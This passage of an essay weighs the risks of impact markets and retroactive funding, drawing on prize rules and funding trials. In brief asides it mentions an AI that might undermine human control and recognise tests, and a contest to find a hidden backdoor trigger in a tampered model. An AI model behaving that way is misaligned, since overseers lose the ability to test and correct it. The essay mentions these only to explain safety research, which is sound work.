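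A participant in the discussion of that post suggested instead that retroactive rewards seem safer for activities that people can repeat and expand if they go well and stop if they go badly, and more dangerous for activities whose effects last after they end. This rule would allow a tutoring programme but exclude many research papers, because nobody can make readers forget a published idea. It is probably better than excluding a field, since it is based on what makes the work dangerous, but someone would have to apply it to each project.

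Another participant wanted to limit or exclude existential-risk projects but keep impact markets for other public goods. Better funding for education, mental health and coordination might help society deal with such risks, even if the market never paid for work on AI.

### The safeguards of 2022

The Impact Markets team, Drescher and two colleagues, ran their market as an ordinary website on a central server. They could switch it off at any time and hide or delete any certificate, and they were ready to keep new certificates hidden until they approved them. They also offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee that would vet projects.

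Drescher planned to focus on articles, papers and some books, because a text has an identifiable owner and a finishing date. It is hard to say who owns the results of a recruitment campaign or when the work of founding an organisation ends. The restriction to texts excludes dangerous experiments but does little about information hazards, which spread mainly through text.

Alexei Turchin's *The future of nuclear war* was one of the texts submitted. A team member who had not yet read it in detail thought it might be the riskiest submission so far, because its speculation could give bad actors ideas, but that it could also be the most valuable.

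This team member was inclined to accept a ban on existential-risk topics for the contest, but also hoped to receive two well-known essays on AI risk, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and one by Paul Christiano, so one option they listed was a ban with exceptions for these two. Ofer replied that both essays had probably done more good than harm. Exceptions would have been easy to arrange for famous essays that thousands had already read, but a new essay by an unknown writer would have needed a proper review. Ofer objected that a promise to accept everything except harmful posts "assumes the problem away", since the difficulty is telling which posts are harmful.

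In the original plan for impact markets, Drescher also considered limiting a market to one topic. A market that accepts only AI safety research automatically excludes terrorist attacks and needs reviewers with expertise in only one field, but it would still have accepted RLHF.

The plan also suggested admitting people only on the recommendation of existing users, perhaps after a course and a quiz. The team asked Ofer whether it would be enough to read every certificate and make the market invitation-only. Ofer agreed that this seemed safer but doubted that it would last. Earlier that year the team had expected its market to end up on a blockchain, and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially worried about markets that nobody could control or shut down. Drescher replied that the team had since moved away from the blockchain, largely for safety reasons.

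### Rewards for exposing bad projects

Reviewers will miss things, so Drescher proposed "exposé certificates". Someone who shows the reviewers that a project on the market is harmful could sell a certificate for doing so, and a funder who wanted the market to succeed would buy it. Another participant thought the market could similarly pay people to flag posts that would help developers build more powerful AI.

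Critics need encouragement because, as Ofer pointed out, people in effective altruism and academia usually avoid criticizing one another's work in public. Paying critics might overcome this reluctance, but it might also attract people who attack good projects or have a friend submit a bad project so they can expose it. The funder would have to pay only for confirmed problems and check for connections between critics and the people submitting projects.

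Publicizing a project can also draw attention to a hazard, as the dispute over transmissible bird flu did. Ofer gave the example of a published list of the most dangerous virology experiments. Campaigners could use it to get the experiments stopped, but it might do more harm than good. Deleting a post can do the same. If one certificate disappears from a public list of 50, curious readers will know which one to search for.

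Critics should therefore be able to report such projects privately, and reviewers should read certificates before publishing them. However, founders can't correct a reviewer's mistake when a refusal comes without an explanation, as it would here.

### How accurate do reviewers have to be?

In the malaria plan with the cancer risk, the investor pays $1 million for an expected income of $3.75 million. Suppose reviewers check the project only when payment is requested. If there is more than a 73% chance that they will recognise a successful project as dangerous and refuse to pay, the expected income falls below $1 million and the investor does not invest. Review at the end can therefore deter people who expect it, even if it is far from perfect.

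When projects are reviewed at the start instead, a founder who is turned down loses little more than the time spent applying, so founders of dangerous projects may as well try. If reviewers miss 20% of these projects, those go ahead, and their investors have good reason to expect payment because the reviewers have already approved the plans. Founders can also reword a rejected plan and apply again. With a 20% chance each time, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of approval, though reviewers with good records should notice the resemblance.

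It helps to do both, with different reviewers at the end. If the second group also misses 20% of dangerous projects, the investor's expected income is only $750,000 even after the first group has approved the plan. This assumes that the two groups make independent mistakes, but a well-presented project that fooled one group would probably be more likely than average to fool the other.

A participant who changed their mind during the discussion with Ofer suggested that founders post their plans before starting. Retroactive funders could then say early that they would not pay. This would keep honest founders from wasting their work, but a founder with a hazardous plan would have to send it to the funder privately.

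### Does a ban remove the most valuable work?

Turchin's essay illustrates the main cost of excluding a field, which is that the same project can look both the most dangerous and the most useful. Suppose investors could finance 100 projects in some field. After costs, 90 are worth $1 million each, five are worth $20 million each, and five do $50 million of harm each. The total is

$90 million + $100 million − $250 million = −$60 million,

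so excluding the field is better than accepting everything. Now suppose reviewers catch four of the five harmful projects but mistake two of the five best ones for harmful and reject them. The projects they accept are worth

$90 million + $60 million − $50 million = $100 million.

Review is clearly better than a ban in this case, and would be as long as reviewers caught more than 40% of the harmful projects on average. But if each harmful project did $1 billion of damage, they would have to catch more than 97% for review to be better. The choice therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst projects could be, which people like Ofer and Drescher disagree about.

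The example also overstates how much a ban would lose, because it counts every rejected project as lost. A funder that refuses to pay for AI safety research retroactively can still give grants for it. The ban loses only the good projects that grant-makers would have missed, though those are the projects impact markets are meant to find.

### What AI safety prizes require

Organisers of prizes already have to decide what to exclude and what to publish. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered $250,000 for new benchmarks in a contest called SafeBench, which ended in 2025. According to its *$250K in Prizes*, entries had to separate safety clearly from capabilities, so that the contest would encourage progress in safety without encouraging general progress in capabilities. Entrants had to make their code and data public by default, but if an entry dealt with a dangerous capability, the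 organisers would decide case by case whether to release the data.

In the end, the organisers did not withhold any of the winning work. The papers, code and datasets of all eight winners are public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The winners include Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications. Another winner, BioLP-bench, tests whether a model can find and correct errors in instructions for biology experiments. The organisers acknowledge that people could use this ability for good or ill.

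Publishing the two hacking benchmarks was probably reasonable. The software flaws in CVE-Bench came from a national database, and government institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to test advanced models. But the screen applies to what a benchmark measures, and a developer can also use a good test of hacking to train a model to hack better.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano helps to run contests for, took a narrower approach in 2026.

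In the Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge, competitors wrote programs that had to predict the average output of a randomly generated neural network's neurons using a fixed amount of computing. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that a very capable AI system might undermine human control only in rare situations and might recognise attempts to test it, so researchers want to predict its behaviour from its internal parts without running it on every input.

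Neither the announcement nor the judging guidelines mention a check for capabilities spillover. The narrow task avoids much of that risk, since a random network does nothing useful and a better way to predict its output has no obvious commercial value. The Center hopes to adapt the methods to trained networks later, and a contest at that stage would need a check more.

The challenge does accept confidential work. AIcrowd, the company that hosts it, lists a $20,000 award for the best algorithmic idea in the final phase. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) allowed competitors for this award to email their explanation privately or post it on a forum. Only public explanations could also win a community prize, typically worth $500 to $5,000, so competitors had a small financial reason to publish.

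The similarly named ARC Prize, a separate contest that rewards AI capabilities, has the opposite rule. In 2026, competitors had to release their solutions as open source before receiving their official private scores. Anyone who discovered something too dangerous to publish would have had to give up the prize.

| Contest | Check for capabilities spillover | Confidential work | Can withheld work win? |
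|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Entries must separate safety from capabilities | Organisers may withhold dangerous data | Yes, but all eight winners are public |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | None mentioned, but the task is very narrow | Competitors may email explanations privately | Yes, for the algorithmic award |
| ARC Prize 2026 | None, since capabilities are the aim | Not allowed | No |

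### Paying before publication

Software security has a well-established way to reward people for findings that are dangerous to publish. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it, often about 90 days, before publishing the details. Many companies pay a "bug bounty" once they have confirmed the flaw, which can be well before publication. AIcrowd did something similar on a small scale in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, where it asked competitors to report security problems by private email and said that feedback could count towards the community prizes.

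An AI safety funder could copy this for a trick that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, because publishing the trick does less harm once the developer has fixed the chatbot. There is no similar fix for a more efficient way to train AI systems, so it would have to stay secret indefinitely. The companies best able to judge its importance would also be the most likely to use it.

Bounties for dangerous ideas could also encourage people to look for ideas that might otherwise have gone undiscovered for years. Software flaws are different because they exist whether or not an honest researcher looks for them, and a criminal may find them first. It would be safer to pay researchers modest amounts for hazards they come across during other safety work than to advertise a large reward for the most dangerous idea anyone can find.

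### If another funder pays anyway

A refusal deters investors only if they don't expect someone else to pay. In the malaria example, they need a 27% chance that some funder will buy the certificate after a success. While retroactive funding for AI safety remains scarce, one large funder's refusal could push the chance below that, but it would matter much less in a market with dozens of funders. Ofer also warned that a carefully vetted marketplace could lose its users to a less carefully vetted one.

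The funder still has good reasons to refuse. By refusing, it keeps its own money out of harmful work and avoids setting an example for other funders. But it can't assume that a project it turned down has stopped.

### Can the organisers correct their mistakes?

One participant in the 2022 discussion argued for trying retroactive funding and fixing problems as they appeared. People can change or stop a scheme they run themselves, unlike a blockchain that nobody controls, and funders can always refuse to buy.

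The White-Box Estimation Challenge shows how well this can work. The best entries in its first phase tended to rely on running the network many times, but the Alignment Research Center was more interested in methods that don't. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give other methods a better chance. They also banned computing that their software couldn't count, and kept reviewing entries after scoring so they could disqualify any that broke the rules.

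However, these organisers could see the problem on a leaderboard within weeks, and a wrong score did no lasting damage. Ofer argued that work on existential risk provides hardly any such feedback, since nobody can reliably say even whether creating OpenAI or Anthropic was good for the world. Organisers may never notice their worst mistake, and even if they do, deleting a certificate won't undo the harm from an idea that has already spread.

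Closing a market also hurts people who have spent time and money on certificates they can no longer sell, so Ofer expected organisers to hesitate, particularly if they had a financial interest in keeping the market open. Drescher suggested closing gradually, by accepting no new certificates, finishing the current contests and letting people export their records. Ofer replied that those records could help another team launch a replacement.

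A funder could make later corrections easier by warning at the start that it may exclude any project at any time. Investors would then demand compensation for that risk, even on harmless projects. If they thought there was a 20% chance that the funder would wrongly exclude the original malaria plan, the plan's expected income would fall from $1.25 million to $1 million, which just covers its cost.

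## How the danger compares with grants, start-ups and ordinary prizes

Existing ways of funding projects can also encourage harm. Venture capitalists profit when a company succeeds but can avoid responsibility for the harm it causes, donors have funded charities that hurt the people they were trying to help, and prize committees seldom ask how reckless a winner was. To argue fairly against retroactive funding, a critic has to show that it would be more harmful than these methods or would increase the harm they do.

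### The charge of a double standard

Austin Chen helped run the prediction-market site Manifold and now works on Manifund, the charity platform that grew out of it. In the discussion of *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, he asked how the danger differed from that of ordinary start-up funding. People who buy shares in a start-up can lose only their stake, and they don't have to post a deposit against every harm the company might do. Chen called it an "isolated demand for rigor" to ask for special safeguards only from people trying to do good. Laws on pollution and working conditions would apply to impact projects as they do to businesses. His rough guess was that impact markets would do better than ordinary ones, because the final buyers at least want to do good.

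Drescher's team, Impact Markets, also observed that prize contests "don't routinely seem to cause catastrophes", even though committees have long rewarded results without estimating what each entrant had risked. The team thought that giving up on impact markets because of their downsides was as misguided as giving up on self-driving cars because someone can fool them with an altered street sign.

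Charities that raise their money in advance have a mixed record too. Drescher's examples include Scared Straight, a programme that was meant to deter young people from crime but made them more likely to end up in prison, and some PlayPumps, which left villages with less safe water than before. One supporter of impact certificates added that effective altruists already push one another to think big and play down the risks. With a certificate, someone at least has to put a number on the result, and if nobody wants to buy it, everyone can see that the project hasn't proved its worth. Ofer replied that feedback can do more harm than good if a disaster is counted as having zero value.

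Chen's criticism is fair when applied to anyone who thinks the existing system handles harm well. But start-ups, grants and prizes each limit harm in ways that an open impact market might not.

### Limited liability and start-ups

Another participant defended limited liability, which is historically unusual. Under full liability, which came first, someone who invests $100,000 in a company also puts their house and savings at risk, so they may turn down ventures that look profitable in themselves. Limited liability gets more new ventures started, and most people think the extra risk is worth it. The participant accepted that work on existential risks might be different, but complained that Ofer and Cotton-Barratt had described the downsides of impact markets without weighing them against the benefits.

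In business, many of the losses fall on lenders, who can charge for the risk. Start-up owners also collect a smaller share of the benefits than investors in an impact market can. Suppose a start-up costs $1 million and its owners receive a fifth of the good it does, while customers and imitators get the rest. Investors will fund it only if the expected benefits exceed $5 million, so it is worth doing as long as its expected harm is below $4 million. If a retroactive funder pays for the full benefit, investors will fund the project once the expected benefits exceed $1 million, and then even a small expected harm can make it a bad one.

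If investors receive a share *s* of a project's benefits and the work costs *c*, a project that only just attracts them has expected benefits of *c*/*s*, so it is worth doing if its expected harm is below *c*/*s* − *c*. Start-ups collect only a small share of the benefits they create, which provides a crude safety margin against harm. The margin fails when a business makes money without benefiting anyone, as a fraud does. A retroactive funder could copy the margin by paying a fifth of what results are worth, but it would then lose many of the good projects it wanted.

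In reply to Chen, one participant wrote that start-ups usually grow if they do well and shut down if they do badly, and that the people they hurt can sue. A company that sells a dangerous heater may have to recall it after the first few fires, whereas a paper that describes a dangerous method may do lasting harm on the day it appears. Some start-ups, AI companies in particular, can also do irreversible harm.

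Drescher also noted that if one company doesn't cause a particular harm, a competitor might do so soon afterwards. Charities have fewer competitors, so the harm they do is less likely to have happened anyway. But they also have much less money, which limits how much harm they can do.

Ofer's main answer was that retroactive rewards let people profit from projects that were not profitable before. For example, an aggressive campaign to recruit people into effective altruism might backfire badly. Nobody can get rich by running one at present, but somebody could if there were a retroactive funder. Ofer added that projects ordinary investors already back don't need an impact market, so its main effect, good or bad, is on projects that would not otherwise be profitable.

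Chen replied that people will always follow financial incentives, so it is sensible to make those incentives reward good work. Ofer saw a substantial chance that, if an existential catastrophe happens, people following their local financial incentives will have caused it, and didn't want to strengthen that tendency. Both expect people to follow financial incentives, but Chen is more confident that the final buyers can make those incentives reward good work, which is hard when the buyers can't see the harm.

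### What a $10 million pledge buys and what it displaces

Suppose donors pledge $10 million to buy certificates in five years' time, and their money earns 10% a year. They have to set aside $6.2 million today, which they could otherwise have spent on grants. Investors who want a return of 20% a year, the middle of the range Drescher assumes, will put in only $4 million now for a payment of $10 million later. The market therefore pays for about two-thirds as much work as the grants would have, and that work has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match them.

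The pledge might produce more value than grants. Suppose a dollar of grants produces $2 of expected value, while investors with special knowledge find projects that produce $4 per dollar. If none of the market's projects is harmful, the pledge produces $16 million of value, compared with $12.4 million from grants. But some investors will back harmful projects. The table shows how much of the investors' money can go to harmful projects before the market loses its advantage over grants, and before its projects do more harm than good overall.

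| Expected net harm for each dollar spent on a harmful project | Market is worse than grants above | Market does net harm above |
|---|---|---|
| $1, as in the project with a 60% chance of success, if it costs $1 million | 18% | 80% |
| $21, as in the malaria plan with the cancer risk | 3.6% | 16% |
| $100 | 0.9% | 4% |

The market can fund quite a few harmful projects and still do more good than harm if the worst are only mildly bad, but almost none if they could be catastrophic. Ofer at first suggested only that the displaced grants were better than the market's projects, then added a correction saying that the market's projects probably have a negative expected value. By these invented figures, that would be true only if a great many projects were harmful or a few were terrible.

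The comparison also depends on what the investors would otherwise have done with their money. Money they would have spent on shares or holidays is new money for good causes, but if they would have given it away, the pledge displaces those donations as well.

### Refused, or merely overlooked?

If a project can go ahead only because of the market, ordinary funders have not funded it, and Ofer counts this against the project. How much it should count depends on whether those funders assessed the project, as a simple calculation shows.

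Suppose one in five proposals in a field is harmful, and each of five funders independently funds 40% of the good proposals it assesses and 10% of the harmful ones. If all five assess a proposal and refuse it, the chance that it is harmful rises from 20% to 65%. If each funder has time to assess only one proposal in ten, the chance that an unfunded proposal is harmful rises only to 23%.

One grants programme suggests that funders often refuse projects for reasons that have little to do with quality. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the blog's programme funded 42 of 654 applications. Scott Alexander told the other 612 applicants that many of them had great ideas, but that he sometimes couldn't assess an idea in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting it, had a conflict of interest, or didn't have enough money. An investor with the right expertise could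 find good projects among those he turned down.

However, the first of those reasons should worry anyone who funds risky research. A proposal may be hard to assess because its dangers are unclear. Even an investor who understands those dangers better than Alexander does has no financial reason to avoid them.

The participant who defended limited liability hoped that established funders would eventually use the market too, and that enough profit would attract traders who could outperform the experts. Ofer thought the selection problem would remain even then.

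### The trials so far

Since 2021 several organisations have tried retroactive funding with real money.

| Trial | Amount | Projects | How the payer set the price | Treatment of possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum contest, 2022 | Budget of about $10,000 | 20 valid entries | Estimated cost of commissioning a similar article | Value capped at ex ante value; one article excluded |
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | $31,000 paid | 18 | Median of five judges, with two offers raised | No penalty |
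| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | $16,000 paid | 12 | Offers after monthly reviews | No stated penalty |
| ACX Grants impact market, 2024 | About $50,000 invested | 12 | As if for a grant certain to succeed | Left to five funders |
| Optimism, 2021–25 | $1 million, then 81.4 million tokens committed | 501 in the largest round | Votes, later a formula | No deduction in the formula |

The EA Forum contest left out investors for legal reasons, so nobody could profit by financing a risky project. Dawn Drescher explains in *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* that the team offered to buy 20% of the impact of each article it liked. Most of the authors accepted, and one negotiated a higher price. The team had expected about 40% of the entries to be new, but only three of the 20 were written after the contest opened. This result fits well with how Astral Codex Ten had described the arrangement, as equivalent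 to a prize that would at best persuade a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

The judges excluded one article because Drescher leaned towards thinking it was slightly harmful, and spent a few extra hours on another before deciding it was probably beneficial. That is a surprisingly high rate of doubtful cases for a contest that accepted only forum posts.

Under the contest's rules, an article could never be worth more than its ex ante value. Ofer complained that the announcement mentioned this only under "Other less important details", while its main slogan was about paying for outcomes instead of promises. Drescher answered that few people read long explanations, and that nobody would study a complicated rule for a chance at a few hundred dollars. Both were right, and even the rule's inventor seems to have found it hard to explain to the people whose behaviour it was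 meant to change.

### Eighteen forecasting projects

The forecasting mini-grants did have investors, who had to be rich enough to count as "accredited" under US law. The original plan, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, was to divide up to $20,000 among the projects in proportion to their judged value. If three projects were judged to be worth $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000, their owners would get $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. Harmful and useless projects would both have earned nothing.

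Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that, at the judges' median valuations, investors profited from only one of the 18 projects, a course on rationality at the University of Maryland. The investor had paid $300 and received $7,500. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two more projects, which brought the total to $31,000. Investors had put in about $33,000, although Chen argued in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that part of this was the value of shares that founders had kept, and that outside investors had spent about $26,000.

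The investors were not very good at predicting what the buyers wanted. They spent $8,000 on subsidies for prediction markets that the judges didn't much want. Nobody backed the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, so its founder built it at his own expense. The judges valued it at $6,000, but he had asked for a valuation of $20,000, so outside investors would have lost money. Alexander gave the trial four out of ten and called the market "in many ways fake", because it had essentially one buyer, a fixed sale date and a small budget.

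Having funders decide together may reduce the danger from optimistic buyers. When five judges valued Devansh Mehta's project to build an impact market for journalism in India, their median valuation was $1,000, but one judge thought it was worth $50,000. In an open market with five separate funders, that judge could have set the price alone. Taking the median reduced the payment by 98%.

Alexander worried that he had undervalued an unfinished project, so he let Mehta and his main investor choose between $1,000 now and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded, with nothing if it failed. If they could count on the full $10,000, waiting would be worth more on average whenever the chance of success was above 10%. That is a reasonable way to reward ambition in a journalism project, but it would be the kind of bet critics fear if the project could do serious harm.

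A reader of Astral Codex Ten did not see how the scheme could hurt anyone, since only the investors would lose money. That was nearly true of these projects, which included a podcast, a student forecasting tournament and a tool for betting with play money.

### Manifund's later rounds

The Manifold Community Fund tried monthly reviews and an automated system for trading certificates. Manifund found that the certificates were all overpriced, perhaps because nobody could bet against them. The best projects had received no upfront money from investors, so an ordinary prize would have worked just as well.

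The ACX Grants impact market of 2024 came closest to the situation Ofer worried about with refused projects, because it was open only to applicants who had not received one of the programme's 33 direct grants. Manifund thought that the obviously good projects already had grants, but that some of the rest were "fantastic" in ways that were not clear at first glance. Investors backed 12 projects, including the first year of an AI safety group in Tokyo, which appears in *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*.

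Five funders, which together were giving away $5–33 million a year, agreed to consider buying the results in 2025. They promised to evaluate each finished project as though it were a proposal with a 100% chance of success. This rule is generous to harmless long shots, but taken literally, it also ignores any chance of harm a project once had. The project with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of doing $10 million of harm would look like a certain $5 million benefit.

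Few profit-seekers joined the Manifund round to exploit it. To attract more interest, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, and one donor added $5,000. This $17,000 was about a third of the money in the market. Investors could take their profits only as money to give to charity, and some of the volunteers strongly disliked being asked to think about profit. The round is therefore weak evidence of how people behave when they can get rich.

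Manifund concluded in 2024 that it had not yet found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. The trials showed neither the main benefit of impact markets nor their main danger, probably because too little money was at stake to attract serious investors.

### Optimism's much larger programme

Optimism's programme was far bigger. Its third round paid 30 million tokens, then worth about $90 million, to 501 recipients, up from 195 in the previous round. Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, reports that 146 people voted on 644 projects, far too many to evaluate thoroughly. Spending an hour on each would have taken a voter 16 working weeks. Some applicants polished their profiles to win votes instead of demonstrating results. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3 Learnings Reflections* concedes that letting voters copy one another's lists did not help them judge more applications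 accurately.

In 2025, Optimism replaced much of this voting with formulas. According to its *Season 7*, the formula for applications would reward growth in users, valuable activity such as deposits, and compatibility between networks. None of these criteria would lower an application's score for causing harm, so one that attracted deposits by taking reckless risks with them could have scored well every month until it collapsed.

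It is unclear how much the rewards changed what people did. Carl Cervone, who analysed the 2025 round for applications, found that 200 of 325 applicants had received money by July. Deposits in the applicants' projects had grown by $800 million, but excluding the two biggest gainers, they had fallen by $235 million. In interviews, younger teams often called the money decisive, whereas established ones said it didn't change their plans. If rewards hardly affect a team's decisions, they won't make it more reckless, so the established projects are a poor test of the danger.

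Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* calls the programme's return unclear and reports cutting the next budgets for applications and developer tools from a combined 16 million tokens to 5 million. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) then announced a pause of at least a year because letting the community allocate money no longer fitted the company's strategy, and did not give harm as a reason. By August 2026 Optimism had committed a total of 81.4 million tokens and expected to release none for this purpose before May 2027.

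Harm gets little attention in this field generally. *Retroactive Funding Ecosystem* (Owocki, 2026) lists five open problems, including how to divide credit and how to stop applicants from gaming the criteria, but none concerns projects that do damage.

### How much does a clean record prove?

The organisers of the four smaller trials reported no serious harm from any of the 62 articles and projects in the table. That would be weak evidence of safety even if every harm were visible. If each project had an independent 4.7% chance of doing serious harm, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. In the malaria example, a 3.8% chance of disaster was enough to make the project not worth funding. If observers notice only one harm in ten, each project could have a 47% chance of doing serious harm and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none.

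Optimism has a longer record, with hundreds of recipients, but most of them made software for one group of blockchains. Neither record has much bearing on AI safety research, where the harm might be a few weeks less to prepare for powerful AI. The organisers also chose their own buyers, and most of the rounds had small budgets and dealt with forecasting, forum posts or software. The rounds did not test what happens when an unknown buyer might pay $1 billion ten years later.

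The long history of prizes is better evidence, since some prizes have been large. But a sponsor usually specifies the goal, so entrants can't win by doing whatever might look impressive later. Most entrants also pay their own costs, which limits how many risky projects they can afford. An impact market removes both limits, which makes it more useful than a prize for neglected work but also more dangerous.

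### Retroactive money for AI safety in 2025 and 2026

These trials involved little AI safety work. In 2023, according to Manifund's annual review, 27 technical AI safety projects on its platform received $1.57 million, while 35 forecasting projects, many of them in certificate rounds, received $76,000. Manifund opened a certificate round alongside an essay contest on AI, but none of the winning essays came through it. Manifund lists no prize rounds for AI safety research in 2025 or 2026.

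In those years, funders paid for finished safety work mostly through ordinary prizes, such as SafeBench's awards for benchmarks and the Corrigibility Research Fund's $75,000 up to the end of September 2026. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) mentions another, a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers had tampered with. Each prize had a known sponsor and a limited budget.

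OscarD wants more such prizes and argues that donors with fast-growing investments could more than double their money by paying later. The best candidates are problems with a checkable answer, such as hardware that proves what a data centre is computing. OscarD also considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, but prefers smaller awards along the way. OscarD advises against public prizes in sensitive areas, but does not discuss a winner who took a terrible risk.

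In *What happened to impact markets* (2026), Chen recalls that nobody signed up for a session he offered on the subject at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander. He concedes that small trials did not prove the idea, because the sums were too small to justify the complications, but he still considers impact markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale. In the comments, he acknowledged that Manifund had never done really large retroactive funding, and described big grants to proven safety groups as a partial substitute.

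He now suggests that founders set up ordinary companies instead of charities. Small funders could buy shares early, and large donors could later pay the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price. The arrangement would then match a start-up exactly, including its limited liability.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* gives the example of Timaeus, an AI safety research group that raised about $600,000 in 2023. Some of its people later helped to found Resolution, which received the $160 million grant in 2026. Manifund calculates that if Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit, its donors would have made 53 times their money had they owned shares. Timaeus is a winner picked with hindsight, and there is no sign that its work did harm. But an investor hoping for a return like that would profit on average from any project with more than a 2% chance of achieving it, whatever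 happened otherwise.
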